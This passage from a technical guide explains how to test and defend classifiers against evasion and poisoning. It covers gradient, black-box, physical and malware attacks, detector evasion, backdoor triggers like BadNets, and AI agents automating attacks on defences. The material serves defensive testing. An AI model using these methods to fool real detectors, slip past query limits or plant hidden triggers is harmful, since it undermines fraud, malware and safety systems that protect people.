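The linear account explains how small changes add up, but not why a model gives weight to patterns that people can't see. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that those patterns do predict the label. Training leads a model to use anything predictive, and in photographs that includes faint texture that a person would never notice.

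A feature is called useful if it correlates with the correct label on average. A useful feature is robust if the correlation holds under the worst change to the input within the attacker's budget, and non-robust if the attacker can reverse it. A dog's ears would be a robust feature, while a faint pattern in the fur might not be.

The researchers added a tiny perturbation to each training image so that an ordinary network misclassified it, then relabelled the image with that wrong class. For example, a photograph of a dog that the network now classified as a cat was labelled "cat". To a person, every label in the set looked wrong. The researchers then trained a new network on this set and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

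If the perturbations had only exploited quirks of the original network, the new network should have learned nothing about real cats. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, it classified 63.3% of the test images correctly when the wrong labels were chosen at random, compared with 95.3% after ordinary training and 10% for guessing. Some of the 63.3% might come from traces of visible features that leaked through. A second version therefore swapped the labels by a fixed rule, such as labelling every dog a cat, so that relying on visible features would lead to wrong answers. A network trained this way still scored 43.7%.

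I find it hard to reconcile a pure "quirk" theory with that. Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment and got similar results, 62.0% and 33.4%.

 Ilyas and colleagues never said that non-robust features cause every adversarial example, though, and there is good evidence that they don't.

Crawford and colleagues trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting weights. If an attack exploits a real pattern in the data, the copies should have learned the pattern too and should react to it. But 64% of the successful attacks at a budget of 1/255 barely moved the copies' predictions, compared with 0.2% at 8/255. Crawford and colleagues call such attacks "adversarial bugs", blind spots of one set of weights. If non-robust features are as useful as ordinary ones, a model should also be able to learn good general-purpose representations of images from them alone.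 Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) question whether it can in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*.

This debate matters to testers mainly because it helps explain transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to fool another. Two models trained on similar data learn similar non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on their mislabelled images, and attacks on the original network most often fooled the designs that had learned most from those images. Adversarial bugs, by contrast, mostly don't transfer. A test that uses only a stand-in model will therefore miss some attacks on the deployed one, especially at small budgets.

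### Testing without seeing inside

Some testers see only the model's answers, as an outside attacker would. If the answers include a confidence score, the tester can estimate the slopes. They query the model once with a feature raised slightly and once with it lowered slightly, then divide the difference in loss by the distance between the two points. That takes two queries per feature, or 2,000 for the malware classifier with 1,000 features and 536,406 for the colour photograph. Testers can save queries by changing many features at once in random directions.

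Attacks can also work without gradients. *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms* (2025) describes a search that evolves inputs to an image generator, favouring those whose images confuse the classifier. Since the generator makes each image from scratch, a perturbation budget doesn't apply, and somebody has to check that the image shows what it's supposed to show.

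If the model returns only a label, the tester can start with an input that already gets the label they want, such as a harmless file's features, and move it step by step towards the malware file. They keep only the steps that preserve the "harmless" label, and stop when they can't get any closer. This usually takes many queries. The card thief in the earlier threat model, limited to 50 payments a day, would need 40 days to make 2,000 queries, and the bank would probably have blocked the cards long before that.

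Transfer attacks, which the tester develops on a substitute model, avoid most of this burden, but the results depend heavily on the choice of substitute. When Goodfellow and colleagues compared an ordinary digit classifier with one trained to resist attacks, examples made on the resistant model fooled the ordinary one 40.9% of the time, compared with 19.6% in the other direction. So it makes sense to try several substitutes. Carlini and Wagner also recommend raising κ, the attack's confidence parameter, and their high-confidence examples transferred from an undefended network to a distilled one.

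A transfer test alone tends to overstate a classifier's robustness. The best CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept more than 64% accuracy against transfer and other black-box attacks but only 46% against an attacker with full access. For MNIST the figures were 95% and 89%. An owner who can give the tester full access should do so, even if attackers are unlikely to have it, because the model may leak or an attacker may find a better substitute model than the tester did.

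### Testing in front of a camera

Vassilev and colleagues mention stop signs that a classifier took for speed-limit signs and people whom a face matcher misidentified because of their glasses. An attacker of this kind can't set pixel values. They control a printed object, and the camera, the light and the viewing angle do the rest. The tester therefore looks for a pattern that works on average over many conditions:

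maximise the average of L(T(x + δ), y) over random transformations T

Each T is a plausible change of angle, distance, brightness or blur. Averaging over these changes matters because they often defeat delicate attacks. In one of Crawford and colleagues' experiments, random cropping, rotation and colour changes restored the correct label for about 86% of examples designed not to transfer. But ordinary PGD examples, at a budget of 16/255, kept their wrong label 95% of the time, so testers can't rely on a camera to remove an attack.

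After the simulation, the tester has to print the pattern and photograph it. A single success in a hundred video frames may be harmless for a door lock that needs ten matching frames in a row, but serious for one that opens after a single match. The test should also include plain glasses as a control. If they cause nearly as many errors as the patterned glasses, the face matcher has a problem with glasses, and the pattern adds little.

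### Malware and payment records

Malware altered to evade a classifier must still do its job. Changing a few bytes of a program at random may stop it from running, whereas a small change to a photograph leaves it a photograph of the same thing. Carlini and Wagner noted that an attacker who evades the classifier with malware that still works has "entirely defeated the malware classifier". The size of the change hardly matters, since nobody is going to look at the bytes and notice something odd.

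S therefore has to contain changes that preserve the program's behaviour. Adding content that the program never uses usually preserves it, but deleting code often doesn't. Spammers also evade filters by adding content. *Adversarial Machine Learning: A 20-Year Survey* (Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to early work by Lowd and Meek on "good word" attacks, in which spammers add words that the filter associates with honest mail. The sales pitch stays in the message however many words are added, so a limit on added words would not reflect the spammer's actual constraint.

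Testing only at the level of features can produce evasions that no working program could achieve. For example, if a detector uses a file's size and its number of imported functions, an optimiser may find that the file would pass with more functions and a smaller size, but no working program with those values may exist. The tester therefore has to build the modified file, run it in an isolated environment, and compare its behaviour with the original's. If it no longer works, the attempt counts as a failure.

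A uniform limit on how far each feature can change doesn't match what an attacker can do to tabular data. Suppose a bank scales every feature of a payment from 0 to 1 and tests its fraud model with an L∞ budget of 0.1, which lets each feature change by up to 0.1. If 1 stands for ten years of account age, the test lets a thief add a year to an account's age overnight. If yes-or-no columns record the card's country, the test allows values such as 0.1, which no real card could have. It may also forbid easy changes, such as splitting a $900 purchase into six payments of $150. The bank therefore learns very little from the resulting robust accuracy.

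A better test sorts the features into those the thief can set, such as the amount and the time, those that follow from others, such as average spending over 30 days, and those out of reach. It then solves

maximise L(x′, y) over possible records x′ with cost(x, x′) ≤ B

where the cost is in money, days or stolen cards. It should also record what the attacker has left at the end. A thief who gets a payment approved only by reducing it from $180 to $4 has technically evaded the model, but the bank can live with that. Many fraud models combine decision trees, which have no slopes to follow, so in practice the tester will use queries, transfer, or a plain search through the allowed changes.

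### Running the test

The tester first writes down the threat model, including the distance or cost function used to measure changes to an input, the limit on those changes, and the number of queries allowed. Choosing these after seeing the results makes it too easy to pick settings that make the results look good. The test should cover the whole system at the cut-off the operator uses, with any resizing, filtering or human review in place.

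With full access, the work then follows four steps, which Carlini and colleagues describe as the ones a human expert takes:

1. Write code that runs the defended classifier on an input and returns its probabilities.
2. Make that code differentiable, so that it yields slopes. This is often the hardest part.
3. Run FGSM to check that the slopes lead towards errors.
4. Extend it to an attack with many steps, such as PGD.

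The attack also has to take account of the defence, which researchers call an adaptive attack. Suppose a second model, D, scores each input for signs of tampering and the system rejects suspicious ones. An attack that ignores D may fool the classifier every time and get caught every time. An adaptive attacker aims at both models together:

maximise L(x + δ, y) − λ · D(x + δ)

The constant λ sets how much effort goes into looking innocent, and the tester tries several values.

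### Masked gradients

A defence masks gradients when it hides or spoils the slopes without removing the adversarial examples. For example, a "defence" for the linear malware classifier could round every feature to the nearest 0.1 before scoring. A very small change to a feature would then usually have no effect on the score, so every slope would be zero. FGSM and PGD would leave the file unchanged, and the classifier would appear perfectly resistant in the test. But an attacker who moved each feature by 0.1 against its weight would still lower the score by exactly 1.0.

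*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) develops attack techniques for three forms of obfuscated gradients. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) also defines these forms.

| Form | Cause | What the tester does |
|---|---|---|
| Shattered gradients | A step such as rounding has no useful slope | Replaces that step with a smooth approximation when calculating slopes |
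| Stochastic gradients | The defence changes the input or the network at random | Averages the slopes over many random runs |
| Exploding or vanishing gradients | The defence feeds outputs back through a network many times, so slopes become huge or nearly zero | Rewrites the problem so that the search avoids the long chain |

Several signs of a faulty evasion test are easy to check. An attacker with full access to the model should do at least as well as one without it, so a black-box attack that beats a white-box attack is suspicious. *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey of the field, reports this pattern in networks trained against FGSM. PGD should beat FGSM, and a larger perturbation budget should never lower the attack's success rate. An attack with no limit on the perturbation is broken if it doesn't succeed nearly every time, because the tester could simply swap in an input from another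 class.

### What to report

Robust accuracy and attack success rate are easy to confuse. Robust accuracy is the share of all test inputs that the classifier still gets right when the tester attacks each one within the budget. Attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed, usually counted only over inputs the classifier got right before the attack.

Suppose a detector correctly classifies 960 of 1,000 test files. PGD fools it on 200 of those 960, and a transfer attack fools it on 150, including 62 that PGD also fooled it on. Together, the attacks fool it on 288 files. Robust accuracy is therefore (960 − 288)/1,000, or 67.2%, and the attack success rate is 288/960, or 30%. Averaging the robust accuracy under each attack would give 78.5%, which is too high because an attacker needs only one method that works.

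With 1,000 files, the sampling error is about three percentage points either way. Somebody else may have a better attack, which is a bigger uncertainty and isn't included in that margin. Robust accuracy measured by attacks is therefore always an upper limit on the true figure, and only a proof can establish a lower limit.

Tekeste and colleagues recommend reporting ordinary and robust accuracy under equal budgets, along with the limits on queries and computing. For black-box tests, a curve of attack success against the number of queries is more useful than a total. If 20% of attacks succeed after 100 queries and 90% after 100,000, the classifier may be acceptable behind an interface that blocks heavy users but a poor choice for a product that attackers can install and query at home.

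### Defences that failed a second test

People who build a defence often overrate it. According to Carlini and colleagues, later work had shown by 2025 that more than thirty peer-reviewed defences were ineffective. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts the main episodes. Carlini and Wagner first evaded ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues then examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and bypassed seven, all of which relied on obfuscated gradients.

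Researchers responded by adopting adaptive attacks as the standard test. But in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen more defences from leading conferences, even though the developers had tried adaptive attacks of their own. This suggests that a supplier's own adaptive test isn't enough, and that a buyer should pay someone with no stake in the product to attack it. The result doesn't mean that every defence fails, because Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen to illustrate a range of strategies.

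No single strategy worked on all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot" be automated. Language models have since automated some of them. In the AutoAdvExBench benchmark, an AI agent receives the code of a defence and must produce 1,000 adversarial images within the usual budgets. The agent succeeds if it cuts the classifier's accuracy to less than half its normal level. The benchmark includes 51 defences from real research code and 24 simplified ones written as exercises. The final version of the paper, by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), gives these success rates for two of Anthropic's Claude models and a combination of agents.

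| Attacker | Exercises broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

Some of the defences may have survived more because their code was messy than because they were robust. In the earlier version of the study, the best agent on real defences, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got only 31 of the 51 running in a usable form. It obtained gradients for 22, made FGSM work on 13 and successfully attacked 11. None of the models broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of TensorFlow, mostly because they kept calling functions that version didn't have. Attempts cost $0.51 to $3.74 per defence, depending on the model.

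These models are now well over a year old, so the 37% is best read as a minimum. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents have also invented white-box attacks on language models that outperform more than 30 existing methods. An attempt costs a few dollars, so an owner can afford to run an attacking agent every time they retrain the classifier. If the agent fails, a human expert should read its logs before anyone calls the classifier robust, since the agent may never have got the code to run.

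## How to reduce evasion

No known measure stops every evasion attack, so owners of classifiers usually combine several. Some measures change the model so that small alterations to the input affect its output less. Others make it harder to find an alteration that works, or catch the error before it causes a loss. ATLAS lists many of these measures as mitigations, and the names used here come from version 2026.07.

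### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, developers attack the model while it is still learning and teach it the correct labels for the attacked inputs. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write the goal as

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over δ in S of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

Here θ stands for the weights of the classifier f, and the average runs over the training examples. The maximum in brackets is the attacker's search from the previous section. The developer looks for weights that keep the loss low even after the attacker has done their worst. In practice, training repeats three steps:

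1. Take a batch of training images and run PGD on each, often for ten steps.
2. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images, keeping the original labels.
3. Attack the next batch using the updated weights.

The developer has to keep making new attacks because the old ones lose their effect as the weights change. A model trained on a fixed set of adversarial examples could learn to handle those and remain vulnerable to others.

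For a linear classifier, the inner maximum can be computed exactly. The malware file in the earlier example scored 0.8 before the attack and −0.2 after it. Ordinary training uses the loss at the original score, 0.37, while adversarial training uses the loss at the lower score, 0.80. Adversarial training can reduce that loss by shrinking the weights on features that differ only slightly between malware and harmless files, since an attacker can easily reverse those differences.

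Deep networks have no such shortcut. With ten attack steps, each training step takes about nine times as long as usual, so a model that normally trains in a day needs more than a week. Bartoldson and colleagues' best network took over 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train, even though the photographs were only 32 pixels square.

The protection also depends on S. A network trained against small pixel changes may still fail on a rotated image. A malware detector needs training on altered programs that still work, and building and running these programs takes far longer than calculating slopes.

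ATLAS lists both adversarial training and defensive distillation under Predictive AI Model Hardening (M0003), although Carlini and Wagner's attacks defeated defensive distillation on every image tested. A supplier who reports having "implemented M0003" should therefore have to name the method used.

### The RobustBench record

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that measures robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, gives the leading results as of July 2026:

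| Dataset | L∞ budget | Robust accuracy | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% |

Both records date from 2024, as does the newest entry on the leaderboard. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) set them by flattening small variations in the internal features of networks that had already undergone adversarial training. The previous records were 73.71% on CIFAR-10 and 59.56% on ImageNet.

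Progress before that was substantial. On CIFAR-10, an undefended network scores 0.00%, Mądry and colleagues' network scores 44.04%, and the leading network in late 2020 scored 65.87%. On ImageNet, the leading network scored only 38.14% until *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) reported one that scored 3.64 points higher.

Still, 75% is far from secure. If someone attacks ten randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images, the record-holding network will get at least one wrong about 94% of the time. An attacker who can choose among many malware files or stolen cards may need only one success.

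AutoAttack can also fail to find attacks that work. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes networks with masked gradients that kept 80–90% accuracy under a standard PGD attack but were fully breakable. It also notes that Tramèr and colleagues found several models whose robustness AutoAttack overestimated. RobustBench restricts the kinds of model it accepts partly for this reason. Flattening small variations could conceivably make gradients less useful too, so the last gain of one or two points deserves more caution than the earlier progress.

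More computing power probably won't close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of many sizes and predicted that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would level off near 90%. Even matching human performance would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips.

Human performance is also about 90%. Three members of the research team labelled the 2,629 images that their best network got wrong under attack. Assuming that people would get the other 7,371 right, the average person would score 90.46%. The researchers judged 727 of the images invalid because the attack had made the object unrecognisable or turned it into something else. Excluding those images raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%. Three colleagues are a very small sample, but the result suggests that 100% is the wrong target for this benchmark.

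*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) offers a geometric explanation for the remaining weakness. Images generated so that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network confidently assigned them to one class varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, while real photographs of a class vary in about 20. The images that the network confidently classifies as "cat" therefore fill so much of the space that a picture of a dog is almost always close to one of them. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones tended to have fewer dimensions per class, but even the best had far more than real photographs do.

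### Must robustness cost accuracy?

Robust networks usually make more mistakes on ordinary inputs. Bunzel compared 186 of them with ordinarily trained networks. Where he could match the exact design, the robust versions were on average 4.0 to 14.0 percentage points less accurate, depending on the dataset and perturbation budget. The gap was 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 network with the record for robustness makes 64 errors per 1,000 unaltered images, while the best ordinary network makes 5.

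Researchers disagree about whether this cost is unavoidable. Vassilev and colleagues call the trade-off inherent, and Bunzel cites a theoretical analysis by Tsipras and colleagues that reaches the same conclusion. A simple example shows how that could be true. Suppose a malware detector can use two kinds of evidence:

- One strong feature is right 90% of the time, and the attacker can't change it.
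- Each of 1,000 weak features averages 0.05 in malware and −0.05 in harmless files, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Averaging all of them gives the right answer 99.9% of the time.

An attacker who can lower every weak feature by 0.1 can give malware the same averages on those features as harmless files. A detector that uses the weak features then misclassifies 99.9% of malware, while one that uses only the strong feature remains 90% accurate with or without an attack. More training data wouldn't help, because the attacker can forge the features that best classify ordinary files.

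But real data needn't look like that. People recognise ordinary photographs very well and also cope with most attacked ones, so there may be no such conflict for images. Both kinds of accuracy have also risen together. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had 87.14% ordinary accuracy, and the current leader has 93.6%. Another recent design, MixedNUTS, combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one and comes within 4.27 points of the best ordinary network.

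Bunzel also cites Pang and colleagues, who argue that a proper definition of robustness could reconcile the two goals. Bartoldson and colleagues' invalid images give this argument some support. If an attack changes an image of a horse so much that people no longer see a horse, a test that still counts "horse" as the correct answer penalises a classifier for agreeing with people.

Whether a method has removed the trade-off between ordinary and robust accuracy depends on what it is compared with. *Robust Alignment* (2026) reports higher ordinary and robust accuracy than rival methods, but those rivals are also defences, so a method can beat them on both measures and still have lower ordinary accuracy than an undefended network. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports that a different add-on improves robustness but modestly reduces ordinary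 accuracy.

Bunzel's comparison also has weaknesses. He took the ordinary accuracies from published work that used varying training recipes, and for ImageNet he chose the original recipes over newer, improved ones, which probably makes the ImageNet gap look smaller than it is. Overall, current methods nearly always reduce accuracy, but nobody has shown that they must do so on real images. An owner should train the same model with and without the protection on their own data and measure the difference in accuracy. Whether the protection is worth that difference depends on the losses, which a later section estimates.

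### Randomized smoothing

Unlike adversarial training, randomized smoothing gives proof that a better attack won't succeed, provided the changes to the input are small. It classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the class that wins the most votes. Training on noisy images gave Goodfellow and colleagues' digit classifier hardly any protection, but randomized smoothing also adds noise when the model is in use, which makes a certified guarantee possible.

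The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ in every feature. Let p be a lower bound on the share of noisy copies that get the winning class. No change with an L2 size below R can alter the outcome of the vote, where

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.326, so

R = 0.5 × 2.326 = 1.16

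In the worst case, the 1% of copies with other labels all lie beyond a flat boundary 2.326 standard deviations from the input. If an attacker moves the input 0.58 straight towards the boundary, which is half the distance, the winning class still gets 88% of the votes. At the full distance of 1.16, its share falls to 50% and the answer can change.

The owner has to estimate p from a sample. If 688 noisy copies all get the same label, the owner can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.99. Even 100,000 unanimous copies would raise the certified radius only to about 1.9. Each certificate therefore takes hundreds or thousands of model runs, which may be acceptable for passport checks but would be expensive for a busy mail server.

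A radius of 1.16 also covers only small changes when an attacker alters every colour value in an image. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, it guarantees protection against changes of up to about 5/255 per value, less than the usual budget of 8/255. For an ImageNet image with 150,528 values, the limit is below 1/255, the smallest step an image file can record.

The certificate doesn't show whether the original label was right. A smoothed detector can label a malware file "harmless" and certify that small changes won't alter that label. The radius doesn't cover rotation, a deepfake, or bytes added to a program, and it applies to one input at a time. A useful report gives the share of test inputs that the detector labels correctly with a radius at least as large as the attacker's budget.

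Noise makes classification harder, so ordinary accuracy usually falls. Raising σ can increase the radius but obscures more of the information the classifier needs. Vassilev and colleagues describe a newer variant that removes the noise with an image-generating model before applying a standard, highly accurate classifier.

Formal verification can also provide a proof, using software that works through the network's calculations to show that no input within the budget gets a different label. It needs no random votes, but according to Vassilev and colleagues it takes a lot of computation, scales poorly and supports only some kinds of calculation, so it suits small networks best. ATLAS puts certified methods under M0003 too.

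### Detectors, restored inputs and ensembles

An owner can leave the classifier unchanged and add a detector that blocks inputs showing signs of tampering (M0015, Predictive AI Adversarial Input Detection). The detector may use statistical tests or a second model. An adaptive attack on both the classifier and the detector can defeat this defence, and Vassilev and colleagues cite work showing that detecting adversarial examples is as hard as classifying them correctly.

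False alarms are a problem even without an adaptive attacker. Suppose a mail service receives a million messages a day, of which 100 are adversarial. A detector that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest produces about 10,090 alarms, of which fewer than 1% are correct.

Input Restoration (M0010) is meant to remove the alteration before the input reaches the classifier, for example by compressing or denoising an image. This can spoil a delicate attack if the attacker didn't expect it, but an attacker who knows about the step includes it in the search for an alteration that still works. MITRE tells users to test restoration against adaptive attackers.

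An ensemble (M0006) combines the predictions of several models. If an attack fools each of three models 20% of the time and their errors are independent, it will fool a majority only 10.4% of the time. But models trained on similar data tend to share weaknesses, and if all three fail on the same inputs, the attack will still fool a majority 20% of the time. An attacker can also search for one input that raises the average loss of all three models, or develop that input on an ensemble of substitute models. Using different features and kinds of model helps more than training the same network three times.

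For cameras and other sensors, the equivalent is Multi-Sensor Fusion (M0009). A printed pattern that fools a visible-light camera may not affect a depth sensor. The benefit disappears if the model relies almost entirely on the camera when it combines the two.

### Making the search harder

Attackers without a copy of the model often learn from its answers. MITRE's Output Obfuscation (M0002) means returning less detail, such as a label without a confidence score. Rounding the score can also help. If a small change to the input moves the score from 0.6931 to 0.6934, an interface that shows two decimal places returns 0.69 both times, so the attacker can't see that the score rose.

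Attacks that need only labels get around this. Vassilev and colleagues report that some succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries, so the owner also needs to limit queries (M0004). With a cap of 100 queries a day, one account would need up to ten days to complete such an attack, but ten accounts could finish it in a day. MITRE therefore recommends limits by user, device and organisation, along with checks for people who switch accounts. Verifying identities (M0019) makes new accounts harder to get.

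A black-box search tends to produce many nearly identical queries. The operator can store a compact fingerprint of each recent input and flag accounts whose inputs are unusually similar. ATLAS covers this monitoring under M0015. An attacker can defeat it by spreading queries over many accounts or varying each input enough to change its fingerprint. It can also flag honest customers, such as a software company that scans every new build of its program and so submits a long series of almost identical files.

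None of these controls stops an attack developed on a stand-in model, which may need only one query to the real system. They are even less effective when customers have the model on their own devices. MITRE suggests keeping the model and its feature calculations on the owner's servers (M0017), so that attackers can't study the preprocessing. This slows the product somewhat, and it may stop working without a connection.

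### Checks outside the model

A second check can catch an evasion if the check relies on different evidence from the classifier. A bank can ask the cardholder to confirm an unusual payment, and a security product can run a suspicious file in an isolated environment after the classifier has passed it. If an attack gets past the classifier 30% of the time and past an independent check 10% of the time, it gets past both 3% of the time. This calculation doesn't hold if one theft defeats both checks, for instance when the thief has the victim's phone as well as the card.

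Human review works best on inputs that people can judge quickly. The phishing detector that Apruzzese and colleagues studied, for example, sent analysts the pages it could not classify with high confidence. Attackers can avoid this review by altering a page until the classifier classifies it as legitimate with high confidence.

Reviewers should therefore also check a random sample of confident decisions, although they will catch few evasions this way. If 100 evasions pass each day and reviewers check 0.5% of everything that passed, they will see one about every two days. That is enough to reveal a continuing attack within about a week, but most of the individual losses will already have happened.

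ATLAS has an entry for human approval, M0029, but it concerns the actions of AI agents.

### Choosing by the attacker's access

An owner whose attackers have several kinds of access needs measures from each of the matching rows.

| What the attacker has | What helps | ATLAS mitigation | Main cost | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A full copy of the model | Adversarial training | M0003 | About nine times the training cost with a ten-step attack, and usually several points of ordinary accuracy | A new white-box attack lowers robust accuracy |
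| A full copy, but only small L2 changes | Randomized smoothing | M0003 | Hundreds of model runs per input and lower ordinary accuracy | Certified radii fall below the attacker's budget |
| A product that contains the model | Moving the model and feature calculations to the owner's servers | M0017 | Slower answers and dependence on a connection | Copies of the model turn up outside the company |
| Queries that return scores | Rounded scores or labels only | M0002 | Customers lose detail they may need | Long runs of queries continue after the scores disappear |
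| Queries that return labels | Query limits, verified accounts and checks for near-identical inputs | M0004, M0019, M0015 | Delays and false alarms for honest heavy users | Similar inputs arrive from many new accounts |
| A stand-in model | A varied ensemble, preferably with adversarial training | M0006, M0003 | Building and running several models | The models make the same errors on the same inputs |
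| Control of the scene before a sensor | Independent sensors | M0009 | Extra equipment and calibration | One sensor is wrong and the combined prediction follows it |
| Only the input, altered by hand | A second independent check and human review | M0029 covers AI agents only | Staff time and delays for customers | Complaints or losses trace back to inputs the classifier passed confidently |

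## How to test a classifier's exposure to poisoning

The measures against evasion all rely on the classifier having been trained on clean data. To test what happens when it wasn't, the tester adds bad examples to a copy of the training data, trains a second model on it, and compares that model with one trained on the original data. Each attempt requires a new training run, whereas an evasion test can try thousands of altered inputs on one model.

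Exposure depends heavily on how the owner collects data. According to *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014), possible targets include classifiers that learn continuously or that owners retrain on data gathered during use, especially where people label little or none of that data. A spam filter that learns from users' clicks is a good example.

### An optimisation problem inside another

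A poisoner has to predict what the victim's training will make of the data. This gives a problem with two levels:

maximise G(θ*) over every P in A

where θ* minimises the average of L(f(x), y) over D and P together

D is the honest training data and P is the set of examples the attacker adds. A contains every addition that the threat model allows, such as "at most 300 payments, all from the attacker's own accounts". The second line is ordinary training of the weights θ. In the first line, the attacker looks for the P that leads the victim to the most useful weights. G measures how useful they are, and it depends on the kind of attack:

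- In an availability attack, G is the average loss on ordinary inputs.
- In a targeted attack, G is the probability that the model gives the wrong class to one chosen input, while accuracy elsewhere stays high.
- In a backdoor attack, G is the share of inputs with the trigger that get the attacker's class, again with ordinary accuracy kept high.

Label flipping and clean-label poisoning describe limits on what the attacker can change. A label flipper can only relabel existing examples, while a clean-label attacker can alter examples but can't choose their labels.

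An exact solution would require retraining the model for every candidate P. Simple classifiers allow shortcuts, but *MetaPoison* (2020) calls the exact problem intractable for deep networks and approximates it. A tester can do the same, but a weak search is as misleading here as in an evasion test.

### Thirty bad points

A nearest-centre classifier is simple enough to poison by hand. It averages a feature over the training examples of each class, then assigns each new file to the class with the closer average. Suppose 1,000 harmless files average 0, 1,000 malware files average 4, and both classes follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The boundary is halfway between the averages, at 2, and the classifier misses the 2.3% of malware that falls below it.

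An attacker now adds 30 files with a value of 10, all labelled harmless. The harmless average becomes

(1,000 × 0 + 30 × 10) / 1,030 = 0.29

and the boundary moves to 2.15. The detector now misses 3.2% of malware, about 40% more than before. But false alarms on harmless files fall from 2.3% to 1.6%, so the overall error rate rises only from 2.3% to 2.4%. An owner who watches overall accuracy would probably see nothing wrong.

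Adding n points at a distance r from the centre of N honest points moves that centre by nr/(N + n). An attacker with few points can compensate by placing them further out. Thirty files at a distance of 100 would move the average of the harmless files to 2.9 and let 29% of malware through. A single file at 292 would do as much damage as the thirty files at 10.

Clipping outliers limits r. If the owner reduces every value above 3 in the harmless class to 3, the thirty files move the average by only 0.09, however far out the attacker puts them. The attacker would need about 108 files to move it by 0.29 again. The owner should calculate the limit from data that the attacker couldn't touch. The bad points inflate the standard deviation of the poisoned class, so a limit of three standard deviations above that class's mean would be 6.1, and the average would move about twice as far as with a limit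 of 3.

### Flipped labels and a crafted digit

Label flipping is the easiest attack to simulate because it needs no new data. In the malware example, relabelling 30 typical malware files as harmless moves the harmless average to 0.12, less than half as far as adding 30 files at 10 does. Random flips are a useful baseline, but an attacker may choose the labels more carefully. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) describes an algorithm by Xiao and Eckert that searches for the flips that most increase a support vector machine's error.

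Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, let the attacker design the example as well. They trained support vector machines to distinguish two handwritten digits, such as 7 and 1, using only 100 images. Their attack has four steps:

1. Copy an image of one digit and give it the other digit's label.
2. Train the classifier with this image included, and calculate how its loss on 500 separate images would change with each pixel.
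3. Move the pixels a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the loss stops rising.

Step 2 is possible because a support vector machine's solution usually changes smoothly when one training point moves slightly. In the runs shown, a single poisoned image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. Flipping the image's label without changing any pixels raised it much less. The finished image looked like a blurred mixture of the two digits.

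That one image was about 1% of a tiny training set, and the attacker knew all the other training images. Biggio and colleagues call this knowledge generally unrealistic and suggest that a real attacker could use similar data instead. One example would have much less effect on a fraud model trained on 2 million payments. The method is still useful for testing a small classifier under something close to the worst case.

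### Backdoors

An error rate of 15% would alert most owners, so a patient attacker might prefer a backdoor. A tester can plant one in a spam filter by following an example in *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025). The tester adds a small watermark to typical spam, labels those messages legitimate, and checks after training whether new spam with the watermark gets through.

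Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, studied a customer who pays an outside firm to train a network and checks it on a private test set. One trigger they tested on handwritten digits was a single bright pixel in a normally dark corner. They tried it with all 90 combinations of true and false digit. In every case, the poisoned network gave the false label to at least 99.91% of the test images with the trigger. Its error rate on clean images was never more than 0.17 percentage points above the unpoisoned network's 0.5%, so the customer would have noticed almost nothing wrong.

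In one experiment, researchers trained traffic-sign detectors to mistake stop signs for speed-limit signs when a sticker about the size of a Post-it note was present. The training collection had 8,612 images.

| | Honest network | Yellow square | Bomb picture | Flower picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on clean signs | 90.0% | 89.3% | 87.1% | 90.2% |
| Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs | 88.3% | 82.9% | 76.3% | 84.7% |
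| Stop signs with the sticker classified as speed limits | not reported | 90.3% | 94.2% | 93.7% |

The averages hide a loss on speed-limit signs, the class the attacker wanted the network to predict. Accuracy on those signs fell by 12 points with the bomb picture. A tester should therefore report clean accuracy for each class as well as the average.

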